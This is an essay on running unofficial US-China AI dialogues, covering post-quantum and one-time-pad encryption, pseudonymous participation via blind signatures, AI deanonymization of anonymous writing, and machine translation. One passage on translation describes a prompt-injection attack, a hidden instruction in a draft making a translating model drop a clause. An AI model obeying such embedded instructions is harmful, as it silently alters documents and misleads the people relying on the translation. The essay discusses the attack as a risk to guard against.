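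An executive order has brought forward the deadline for American federal agencies to switch to post-quantum encryption, from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An agency that used older encryption in 2029 to send something that must stay secret for 25 years would be relying on that encryption until 2054.

Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that raises some doubt about the mathematics behind two of the replacements, the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say this research is unrelated to the weaknesses they have kept secret.

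Governments can therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that a spy has to break both. If each government thought there was a 30% chance that the old method would fail within 25 years and a 10% chance that the new one would, the chance of both failing would be 3%. That assumes the failures are independent, but a single AI system very good at mathematics might break both methods.

Officials can avoid these public-key methods by exchanging keys in person, as in CATALINK. The ciphers that use such keys have resisted attack better so far. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to improve an attack on AES, the most common of these ciphers, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use.

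The method of 1963 is safer still. An official adds a random digit to each digit of her message and drops any tens, so 7 plus 5 becomes 2. A spy who sees the 2 learns nothing about the original digit, because every digit from 0 to 9 was equally likely to produce it. No computer or mathematical discovery can change that. But the official must never reuse the random digits. Soviet spies and diplomats did so in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of their messages. She also needs a tag to detect changes, and the simple kind in the inspections example is equally safe from new mathematics if the two governments use new secret numbers each time.

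The random digits have to be as long as all the messages combined, so the method is impractical for ordinary internet traffic but workable for an incident line. A thousand messages of 2,000 characters would need about two megabytes, and a courier could carry thousands of times as much on a memory card. But if somebody copied the card on the way, all the digits on it would be useless.

Random digits on a card would also spare Chinese officials from having to trust a public-key method proposed by Americans. They will have good reason to suspect any such method, because Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses that the companies have not described to China. Testing the method may not settle the question. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack which recovers keys is easy to check, but experts may struggle to confirm one that only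 speeds up codebreaking. If each government supplies a card and their devices add the two sets of digits together, each has to trust only its own digits, because an outsider who knows everything about one card still cannot read the messages.

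## Taking part under a pseudonym

Encryption hides a message from outsiders, but its recipients usually know who wrote it. Some researchers might join a dialogue on AI only if even the other participants didn't know their names.

### Who knows the speaker's name

Most unofficial dialogues rely on non-attribution, which means that participants know who is speaking but may not tell outsiders. They usually use the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide that the American research institute RFF wrote for its own events. Chatham House's published wording lets participants use what they hear but reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speaker or of anyone else present. An American may therefore report that somebody thought China could accept inspections, but not that the speaker came from Tsinghua. The Rule depends on everyone's honesty,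 because if a delegate broke it by giving her government a full account with names, the others would probably never find out.

When someone uses a pseudonym, even the other people in the conversation don't know her real name. They can still connect what she writes over time, so the pseudonym can gain a reputation. In July 1947 the journal *Foreign Affairs* published an article signed "X", which argued that the United States should contain Soviet expansion. George Kennan, who wrote it, ran the State Department's policy planning staff and did not want readers to mistake his opinion for official policy. Readers had no earlier work by "X" to check, but the journal's editor knew who he was and vouched for him by printing the article.

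Full anonymity also prevents participants from telling which remarks came from the same person. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War to poll experts, comes close to full anonymity. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. An administrator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts may revise their own. After a few rounds, the administrator reports the group's answer, usually the median. Panel members don't learn who gave which answer, although the administrator may know.

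### The case for pseudonyms

The argument for letting people join a dialogue under pseudonyms runs as follows:

1. Some of the people who know most about AI, such as company researchers and Chinese scientists, cannot speak freely under their own names.
2. Others could judge what they say without knowing who they are.
3. A pseudonym would protect them.
4. A dialogue would therefore gain by admitting them.

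There is no known AI negotiation that has worked this way, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Open letters show that many AI company employees are wary of using their names. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. About half of the more than 450 signers withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

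The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was less of a challenge to employers, and two of the companies endorsed it. When a GitHub user copied its list of signatures on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24%, were anonymous, and the rest gave their names. But joining a dialogue with Chinese experts could be riskier than signing a letter. A pseudonym also would not free an engineer from her confidentiality agreement or from export rules.

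Chinese scientists face greater restrictions, but a pseudonym may not help them much. If the Chinese government knows a scientist's identity, she will be no freer to depart from the official line. Taking part without its knowledge would mean secret contact with foreigners, which investigators could treat as spying if they found out. Organisers probably cannot hide participants from governments, as Guest and colleagues argued. A pseudonym could therefore protect a Chinese scientist from the press, online attacks and perhaps her colleagues, but not from the state.

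### Judging an argument without a name

Listeners don't always need to know who is speaking. If an engineer says that a safety test misses a particular failure and gives an example, others can run the test themselves. An American might even dismiss a good idea on learning that it came from a Chinese military institute. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting Delphi studies, likewise says that a panel might reject ideas because of who proposed them. It also warns that anonymous panel members are not accountable for their votes.

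Experiments on Delphi are fairly encouraging. In 16 comparisons with a simple pooling of people's separate estimates, Delphi groups did better in 12, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies and worse in one. But they showed no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group, and many experimenters used simplified versions of the method. Delphi also combines anonymity with feedback and repeated rounds, so these results do not isolate the effect of anonymity.

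Experimenters can score a forecast or a factual estimate against the right answer. But if a pseudonymous participant says that the Chinese military would accept a limit on autonomous weapons, nobody can test the claim, and the position she holds matters a great deal.

### Proving a job without giving a name

Someone who claims to be an engineer at a leading AI company might be a student or an intelligence officer. The organisers of the February letter addressed this by verifying every signature while letting signers stay anonymous to the public, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Signers had to trust whoever verified their identities.

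Signing an official petition requires similar trust. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum blockchain project, points to the European Citizens' Initiative, through which a million people can ask the European Union for a law. In 18 of the 27 member states, signers must give the authorities a national identity or passport number. The group argues that a court or government seeking names will press whoever checks people's eligibility.

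Cryptography can let the checker verify participants without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. David Chaum invented one way to do this, the blind signature, in the early 1980s. He compared it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer never sees.

Suppose an engineer wants to join a dialogue under the name Heron. A university that both countries' participants accept will issue the credentials. It publishes the numbers 55 and 3, and keeps 7 secret.

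1. The engineer's device creates a signing key for Heron and calculates the fingerprint of its public half. Say this is 51.
2. She picks a secret number, 2, and uses it to disguise the fingerprint. She multiplies 51 by 2³, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 23.
3. She shows the university proof of her name and job, and hands over the 23. The university checks that she is eligible and has not had a credential before. It raises 23 to the power of 7, divides by 55 and gives her the remainder, 12.
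4. She divides 12 by her secret number and gets 6. This is the university's signature on 51, although the university has seen neither 51 nor 6.
5. Later she joins as Heron and shows both numbers. Anyone can cube the 6, divide by 55 and see that the remainder is 51.

$$51\times 2^3\equiv 23,\qquad 23^7\equiv 12,\qquad 12\div 2=6,\qquad 6^3\equiv 51\pmod{55}$$

This works because, with these numbers, raising to the power of 7 undoes cubing. When the university signs 51 × 2³, the result is its signature on 51, multiplied by 2, and the engineer can remove the 2. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret power from the published numbers.

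The university's records now contain the engineer's name beside 23 and 12. Any other participant's fingerprint could also have become 23 with a different secret number, so the records don't link her to Heron. Better codebreaking would not change this, although it might let someone forge new credentials. The university could still cheat by using a different secret power for each applicant, so the engineer should check her signature against the published numbers. She should also wait before joining, because if Heron appears five minutes after she collects her credential, the university can guess that she is Heron.

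The list of applicants is itself sensitive, because anyone who obtains it can see who was interested. A professional body could avoid this by giving a credential to every eligible member, whether or not they planned to take part.

To stop one person from posing as several, the university signs only once for each name on its list. Each signature covers a single fingerprint, so a participant using the name Heron can't also register as Crane. But the university could invent a hundred participants of its own, and nobody could tell their credentials from real ones. Requiring a second signature from an institution in the other country would make this harder, but no signature can stop a real engineer from lending her credential to an intelligence service.

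If Heron makes threats or posts stolen secrets, the organisers can block her key, but the blind signature prevents anyone from finding out who she is. Cryptographers have developed other methods with different trade-offs between anonymity and accountability.

- With a group signature, anyone can check that some member of a group signed a message, but only the group's manager can find out which member.
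- A ring signature proves that someone on a list signed, and there is no manager. The signer makes up the list from other people's public keys and doesn't need their consent. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, who introduced the method in 2001, imagined a cabinet member using it to leak a secret to a journalist.
- An anonymous credential certifies several facts about its holder and lets her prove only the ones she chooses. An engineer could prove that she works for one of eight leading companies without revealing which.

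| Method | Who sets it up | Protection against one person posing as many | Who can unmask an abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind signature | An issuer who checks names | The issuer signs once per person | Nobody |
| Group signature | A manager who admits members | The manager can tell who signed each message | The manager |
| Ring signature | The signer alone | None in the basic version | Nobody |
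| Anonymous credential | An issuer who certifies facts | A design that allows one pseudonym per dialogue | Nobody, unless the designers add a way |

Ring signatures suit a single leak better than a dialogue. An engineer who uses one to hide among 50 colleagues without asking them puts all 50 under suspicion, and a harsh employer or government may question every one of them.

A group signature would let organisers unmask a participant in cases of serious abuse. They could divide this power among an American, a Chinese and a Swiss trustee so that none of them could use it alone. If all three had to agree, any one of them could block a demand from the other two countries' governments. If two were enough, the trustees could act even when one refused, but the American and Chinese governments could together force their trustees to reveal a name. In either case, the organisers would need to define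 abuse in writing beforehand and exclude unwelcome opinions from the definition. Where blocking a participant's key is enough to stop the abuse, it is safer for nobody to have the power to unmask.

### Sixty-four people

Even a perfect credential hides its holder only among the people who could have one, a group cryptographers call the anonymity set. Suppose 64 people in the two countries are eligible for a dialogue on testing AI models, and one of them takes part under the pseudonym Heron. She mentions a public holiday that shows which country she lives in, and half of the 64 live there. Later she complains about a computing cluster that only one company uses. One in eight of the remaining 32 people works for that company, so Heron must be one of four people.

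$$64\times\frac12\times\frac18=4$$

An employer that wanted to find Heron could question all four. If 10,000 people had been eligible, the same two slips would have left 625 possible matches. Organisers can help by asking for as little proof as possible, because a credential that names the holder's company reveals from the start something she might otherwise have kept private.

A lasting pseudonym protects its user less with each use. If each meeting reveals one new fact that fits half of the remaining candidates, only one of the 64 will be left after six meetings. Heron needs several meetings to build a reputation, but others can use the same record to identify her. She could start again under a new name, but she would lose that reputation.

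### Recognising people by their writing

AI models can now identify many people from a short piece of their writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right person in 55% of cases when given a single review, without web access or a list of candidates.

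The model's success rate on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. The best possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the model identified about nine in ten of those it could have. A list of the people eligible for a dialogue would help a spy in the same way, and would probably be much shorter.

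Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a useful guide to which of its guesses were right. When it gave an answer a confidence of 25% or more, the answer was right 87% of the time, so someone trying to identify a pseudonymous scientist could ignore the answers below that level and act on the others.

People with little public writing were much safer. Desai and colleagues had the model rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unfamiliar. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes a similar pattern with an earlier model. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from 125 unpublished words, but it failed to identify a friend of hers who had written little in public. It instead guessed two other people from the friend's circle, one of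 whom was Piper. A wrong guess like that could get a scientist's colleague into trouble.

A text's subject, like its style, can reveal who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave an older model only a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five experts in the field had written it. The model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Twenty researchers who tried the same task on some of the papers were right only 11% of the time. A score below chance suggests a problem with the human test, so chance is the better comparison. Finding Heron among the last four candidates is a similar task, and the newest models would probably do better than the one tested.

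Models that can search the web can identify people by combining scattered clues. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed names and other direct identifiers from 338 profiles of people who commented on Hacker News, a technology forum. AI agents then identified 67% of them, and nine in ten of the names they gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These people had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than someone trying to hide. But the agents also identified an estimated nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. Participants in a technical dialogue would naturally discuss their past research too.

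Rewriting a text with AI, which machine translation also does to some extent, only partly protects the writer's identity. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of a smaller set of private reviews, the share of writers identified fell from about 41% to 15%, both for that model and for a second one. For research papers, it fell only from 35% to 31% with one of the models, presumably because the ideas stayed the same.

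Models can also imitate people whose writing they can identify. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 4.7, wrote comments in the style of 166 Reddit users whom it had identified from their real comments. For 45% of them, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. Someone could use this to make an innocent scientist look like Heron. Heron's signing key proves which messages came from Heron, but a scientist whose employer wrongly suspects her has no comparable way to prove that she isn't Heron.

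A pseudonym therefore protects eminent, prolific scientists least, and they are the people organisers most like to invite. It should work better for a company engineer who knows the systems well but has written little in public. It is less clear how well models would recognise scientists who write in Chinese, since the conference reviewers wrote in English.

### Who speaks, and for whom

The strongest reason to keep pseudonyms out of diplomacy is that a statement's significance depends on who makes it. If a vice minister's adviser says that China could accept inspectors in its data centres, American officials should start work on a proposal, but the same remark from a doctoral student would be only one student's opinion.

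Kennan's article became much more important once people knew who had written it. Arthur Krock of The New York Times had seen an earlier version and recognised it, and the press soon named Kennan. Because readers now knew that the author helped to plan American policy, they took the article for a statement of that policy, which Kennan had hoped to avoid.

A credential can prove that Heron works for a ministry, but not that the ministry agrees with her or that she is speaking independently. Beijing could tell ten real scientists to join under ten pseudonyms and give the same reassurance. Their credentials would all be valid, but their statements together would deserve no more weight than one. With named delegates, organisers can at least ask who prepared them.

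Pseudonymous participants also cannot have a drink together after the formal session, when organisers say much of the useful talk takes place. These are good reasons not to use pseudonyms for making promises, bargaining or explaining a government's intentions. They matter less when others can check a claim, or can use it regardless of who made it.

Technical review is the clearest case. If American and Chinese scientists design a sealed device to measure how much computing a data centre does, a pseudonymous engineer could explain how to fool it. The designers can try the trick, and if it works, they have found a real flaw even if the engineer is a spy. But if no one reports a flaw, they should not conclude that the device is secure, because a spy who found the worst flaw would keep it secret.

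Warnings can also be useful without the author's real name. An engineer might report that a widely used safety test no longer catches a certain kind of deception, and other developers could then check their own results for the problem. If her first few warnings proved accurate, readers would take the next one under the same pseudonym more seriously. But the most valuable warnings often contain facts that only a handful of people know, and those people become the anonymity set. If an engineer reports an accident that she and six colleagues witnessed, she is one of only seven possible sources, however good her credential is.

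Pseudonyms could also help experts find out how many others share their opinion. The organisers of the February letter accused the Pentagon of playing Google and OpenAI off against each other, a tactic they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A verified count of signatures can show how many people agree without revealing any names. American and Chinese engineers could hold a similar vote on which AI failures are serious enough to report to the other country, for example. Blind signatures would ensure that each engineer voted only once, but could not show whether a government had told its engineers how to vote.

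Finally, a participant could make a proposal under a pseudonym so that others criticise the idea rather than its source. An American official might suggest that both countries let inspectors count the chips in their largest data centres, and learn from Chinese engineers that the count would miss computing power rented abroad. She would not learn whether Beijing would agree, because that would require someone to make the proposal under their own name to a person who could answer for the Chinese government.

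## Machine translation in unofficial talks

An American engineer and a Chinese engineer who want to compare safety tests may not share a language. Translators and interpreters translate documents and live speech, settle what technical terms mean, and notice misunderstandings. They also keep what they hear confidential. Software now translates documents quickly and cheaply, and it is improving at live speech. It is less reliable at detecting misunderstandings, and whether the material stays confidential depends on who controls the computer that processes it.

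### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. In English, "safety" mostly refers to protection from accidents, and "security" to protection from enemies. When an American proposes a session on "AI safety", she may be thinking of a model that escapes its developer's control, while her Chinese counterpart may also be thinking of hackers, leaked data and threats to the state.

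In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, because of standards that China's internet regulator released three months later. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 main risks, and the first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standards.

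The companies therefore knew what *anquan* means to their regulator. But a company can worry about both the censors and losing control of its models, so the standards don't prove Singer wrong. An American delegate who wants to know what a Chinese company means by *anquan* has to ask about a particular harm, such as a model that copies itself to another server.

Translating a text back into the original language, a common check, would not show that software had chosen the wrong meaning of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". If the software turns *anquan* into "security" and "security" back into *anquan*, the result matches the original even if the speaker meant safety. An interpreter who knows the subject can stop and ask the speaker which was meant.

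The two governments' accounts of the September 2026 summit used different names for the technology. According to Stan, the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), an English report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". Software would translate each text correctly and leave the difference visible. A human translator trying to be helpful might write "AI" in both, which would be easier to read but would hide the difference.

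Ordinary diplomatic words can mislead too. Decoding China's *Key Terms* is a dictionary of expressions whose official Chinese meaning often differs from the usual one at the United Nations.

### How scientists wrote shared glossaries

American and Chinese scientists had been discussing nuclear arms control unofficially for almost 20 years when they decided to write a glossary. They knew each other well and had interpreters and bilingual colleagues, but they kept finding that they understood the same terms differently. According to the preface to the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, the Chinese group drafted the first list of terms in 2006. The two groups revised it by email and at joint meetings, outside experts in both countries reviewed it, and the scientists settled the final text in November 2007.

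Most of the roughly 1,000 terms had an obvious equivalent, so the scientists paired them. Where a term had a single meaning in one language but several renderings in the other, they wrote a common definition in both. Some terms meant different things even within one language, for example to soldiers and to diplomats, so they listed each meaning. They took definitions from international documents where they could, and then from government ones, which left less room for either group to insert its own preferences.

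Even so, the title has the *anquan* problem. The English version uses "nuclear security", while the Chinese uses *he anquan*, which can also mean nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese documents use a separate word, *anbao*, for nuclear security. AI experts could adopt a similar convention.

Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) reported the book's release in Washington that November. The National Academies say the book led to an official glossary by the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The five governments set up a working group in 2011, which China coordinated from 2012 to 2015, and presented the glossary at a 2015 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) is a later edition in Chinese, English, French and Russian.

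The Academies are describing the success of their own project, but this is one of the more convincing cases of unofficial work carrying over into official work. The official glossary covered the same subject, and China took charge of it soon after Chinese weapons scientists helped write the unofficial version. The US Department of Energy had also sponsored the American work, so at least one government wanted a glossary from the start. The official text still came nine years after the first discussion, which would be far too slow for AI.

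The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue chose to write parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the terms for itself. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) came out nearly five years after the dialogue began. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

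| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what humans predict |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | Not an official military term; humans confirm critical steps, such as the target and the strike |
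| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | People can understand how a system works, but without harm to national interests |
| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the closest idea is a commander's decision on how to carry out an order |

A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if its operator can call it back. It does not meet the Chinese test for an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the operator can stop it. A treaty that banned "unacceptable autonomous weapons" might therefore leave almost every such drone legal, and an American reader would not learn this even from a perfect translation.

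A glossary can also help two English speakers. The American experts define a catastrophic risk partly as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population. Permanent harm to 70 million people would meet that threshold in the United States, which has about 340 million people, but not in China, where 70 million is only 5% of the population. The experts call a risk "existential" if it would permanently harm a fifth of humanity, although many philosophers reserve that word for extinction or irreversible collapse.

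Founders Pledge credits the dialogue with helping both sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy". The published definitions support the more modest claim that each side can now see where the other's understanding differs, which is still useful to a negotiator. Guest and colleagues suggest that writing a glossary can also be a good first joint project, since it gives experts a practical task before they turn to harder disagreements.

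### How good the software is

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual contest in which researchers compare translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which professional annotators judged translations of whole documents. The organisers deliberately chose harder texts, which suggests that systems already handled easy ones well.

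The contest is only a rough guide for diplomacy. It tested translation from English into Chinese but not from Chinese into English, the direction most American readers need. It also used texts such as news and social media posts, where a wrong word matters less than in a draft agreement.

Buyers should be careful with automatic scores. Some systems produce several translations of a sentence and pick the best with scoring software. If the contest grades them with similar software, they have an advantage that may have little to do with quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of this bias and treats human judgement as more reliable. For 2026, WMT planned to have people compare translations side by side. It also considered testing whether systems follow a glossary supplied with the text. That ability would be very useful in a dialogue, because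 organisers could give the software their agreed terms.

Live speech is harder to translate. Chinese puts a long description before the noun and English usually puts it after, so an interpreter working from Chinese may have to wait for the noun before starting the English sentence. Software that waits longer makes fewer mistakes but falls further behind the speaker. Many systems also work in stages, turning speech into text before translating it. If the first stage gets 95% of sentences right and the second gets 95% of those right, only about 90% are translated correctly.

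ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported in July 2025 that its Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 system could speak a translation between Chinese and English about three seconds behind the speaker, which is close to a human interpreter's delay. In the company's own evaluation, professional interpreters judged its output more than 70% correct on difficult material. Accuracy of 70% might be enough to follow a lecture, but a delegate who relied on it could easily miss a concession or hear one that nobody had made. Newer systems are probably better.

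Professional interpreters also make mistakes, especially when tired, but they usually know when they have missed something. They can ask the speaker to repeat a number, or warn the chair that two people are using the same word in different ways. Guest and colleagues want facilitators to watch for participants talking past each other. Software could help by showing both languages on screen, so bilingual participants could catch errors as they appeared.

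### Whose interpreter is in the room

At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Richard Nixon talked privately with Leonid Brezhnev using only the Soviet interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev. Nixon later explained that Sukhodrev was a superb linguist and that Brezhnev would speak more freely with only one other person in the room. The arrangement also kept out the State Department, from which Nixon was hiding much of his diplomacy. Nobody has shown that Sukhodrev misled him, but no American took notes, so Nixon's officials had to rely on the president's memory or on what the Soviets chose to tell them.

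NBC News reported in May 2025 that Steve Witkoff, who does not speak Russian, had relied on Kremlin interpreters in three meetings with Vladimir Putin. He could not check whether they had softened a remark, or follow what the Russians said to each other.

Participants in unofficial talks have the same problem on a smaller scale. A Chinese scholar may be careful in front of an interpreter who also works for a ministry. Translation software removes the interpreter, but whoever controls the computer it runs on could still read what was said.

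| Arrangement | Who could obtain the conversation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service | The company that runs it, and any government that can compel or hack the company | A full copy may remain on a foreign server |
| One model on a laptop with no internet connection | Whoever controls the laptop | The other delegation has to trust it |
| A separate offline model for each delegation, with the outputs compared | Each delegation | Both models may make the same mistake |

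Good translation models can now fit on a laptop. Gowda et al. (2026) describe a contest to shrink such models, in which the standard starting point was Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it would take up about six gigabytes. Chinese developers also publish translation models, such as the one in the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025). An American delegation could therefore use Google's model and a Chinese delegation a Chinese one, so neither would have to trust software the other had chosen.

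Suppose a joint statement has 50 important clauses, and one model has a 2% chance of mistranslating each. The chance of at least one error is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%.$$

If comparing the two models' versions exposes 80% of the errors, the chance that an error goes unnoticed falls to about 18%. But models learn from many of the same texts, so they may make the same errors. If the comparison exposes only 30%, the chance is still about 51%. For example, if both models wrongly translated *anquan* as "security", comparing their versions would not expose the error.

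Language models follow instructions, so somebody could also hide an instruction in a draft to make the model translating it leave out a clause. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) records that a diplomat in the audience raised this kind of attack at a February 2026 panel on AI in negotiations. Comparing two models' translations would reveal the omission only if the instruction failed on one of them, so a bilingual person should still read the original of an important text.

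### Who could join, and what it would cost

Replacing interpreters with software would hardly change the cost of a large dialogue. Interpreters work in pairs because interpreting live speech is tiring. If each charged $1,200 a day, a pair would cost $4,800 for a two-day meeting. That is less than 5% of the $100,000 cost of the cheapest sessions that Founders Pledge describes.

Machine translation could make small, frequent meetings affordable for a university laboratory or a small charity. If two interpreters each charged $600 for half a day, a weekly video call would cost $60,000 over 50 weeks, while software might cost a few hundred dollars. The calls could then include engineers who know the systems well but speak only Chinese.

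For many Chinese experts, however, needing the Party's permission is a greater obstacle than English, and translation software doesn't remove that need. Machine translation may make a larger difference for people in other countries. A meeting in six languages has 15 language pairs, so few small organisations can afford to hold one with human interpreters.

Participants could also use translation software on their phones at the bar after the formal session, where interpreters in a booth can't help them. But the phone's microphone has to be on, and people are less frank when they might be recorded. A model that runs offline on the phone is safer than a cloud service, though the other person still has to believe that it isn't saving the conversation.

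Machine translation saves the most time and money on reading. Siddiqui and colleagues studied 30 Chinese documents in the original, which would be expensive to have translated for a team with no Chinese speaker. If each came to 6,000 words in English, a translator working at 2,500 words a day and 12 cents a word would need 72 working days and charge $21,600. Software could produce a rough version within hours for a few dollars. Paying a professional to redo the most important tenth would add about $2,200.

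Machine translation can also save time. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Chinese guidelines on AI standards that came out in July 2024 but were translated by CSET only in October 2025. Software could have given Americans a rough version on the first day. Translation software cannot shorten another delay that CSET describes, in which China's standards body often waits months before disclosing the full text of new safety standards.

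Machine translation could also make readers less reliant on intermediaries. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines how Chinese posts and translations present four Western essays on AI. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four, but only 43% of the Chinese versions mentioned it. One translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". A Chinese scientist who ran the original essay through good translation software could see what the translator had changed.

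The best evidence that machine translation helps people deal with each other across languages comes from online trade. In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. In a 2019 article in *Management Science*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu compared American exports to those buyers with exports elsewhere and estimated that the system increased exports by 10.9%. The effect was stronger among inexperienced buyers, which suggests that translation helps newcomers most.

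The same may be true of newcomers to a dialogue, but the 11% increase on eBay is no basis for predicting a similar increase in diplomacy. A delegate who misunderstands a promise may find out only when a government breaks it, whereas a shopper who misreads a listing can look at the photograph and return the item. Buyers on eBay also wanted to trade already, but some governments don't want their experts to talk.

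### Fluent mistakes and useful ambiguity

Older translation software often made its errors in clumsy sentences, so readers could tell something was wrong, but a modern model can mistranslate a sentence into perfect English. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so a slip can easily turn 300 million dollars into 3 billion. Charlie Posniak, a Harvard researcher building AI tools for negotiators, told the panel that one can't necessarily verify a model's fluency in world politics, Digital Watch reports. Another speaker, Robyn Scott, warned that people using a system that is nearly always right start "sleeping at the wheel". Delegates can protect themselves by reading numbers, dates and promises back to each other.

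Software may also make a sentence more specific than the speaker intended. Chinese can leave out the subject, so a delegate can say *yingdang zanting xunlian*, "should pause training", without saying who should pause. English normally needs a subject, so a model may add "we" or "you". *Yingdang* is also ambiguous, since it means "shall" in Chinese laws but may mean only "should" in conversation. A careful interpreter would ask the speaker what they meant or keep the English equally vague.

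Governments sometimes need vague wording. After the spy-plane collision near Hainan in 2001, Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without clearance. Beijing told its public that the Americans had used *shenbiao qianyi*, a phrase for a deep apology. Washington maintained that it had not apologised, and China released the crew. A program that compared the English and Chinese versions would have flagged the difference, and fixing it might have kept the crew in China longer. Organisers should therefore let participants decide which mismatches to resolve.

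Translation models may also be biased. China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's named some but added similar praise. These answers are a reason to test how Chinese models translate, but they don't prove that the models mistranslate, since a model that avoids a subject in conversation may still translate it faithfully. American models may have slants that Americans don't notice. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official on the Harvard panel, argued that models need training in many languages because each language carries its own assumptions. Human translators can distort texts too, as the one who removed "CCP" did.

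The slowest harm to appear would be a loss of people who know the other country well. About 11,600 Americans studied in China in the 2018–19 academic year, but only a few hundred did in 2022–23. The pandemic and worsening relations explain that fall better than translation software does, but good software gives students one less reason to spend years on Chinese. Students who do so also learn which officials matter, what a joke means and when a polite answer is a refusal. Organisers could help keep such people employed by hiring one bilingual specialist for every meeting, even when software does most of the interpreting. At $1,200 a day, that would add $2,400 to the cost of a two-day session.
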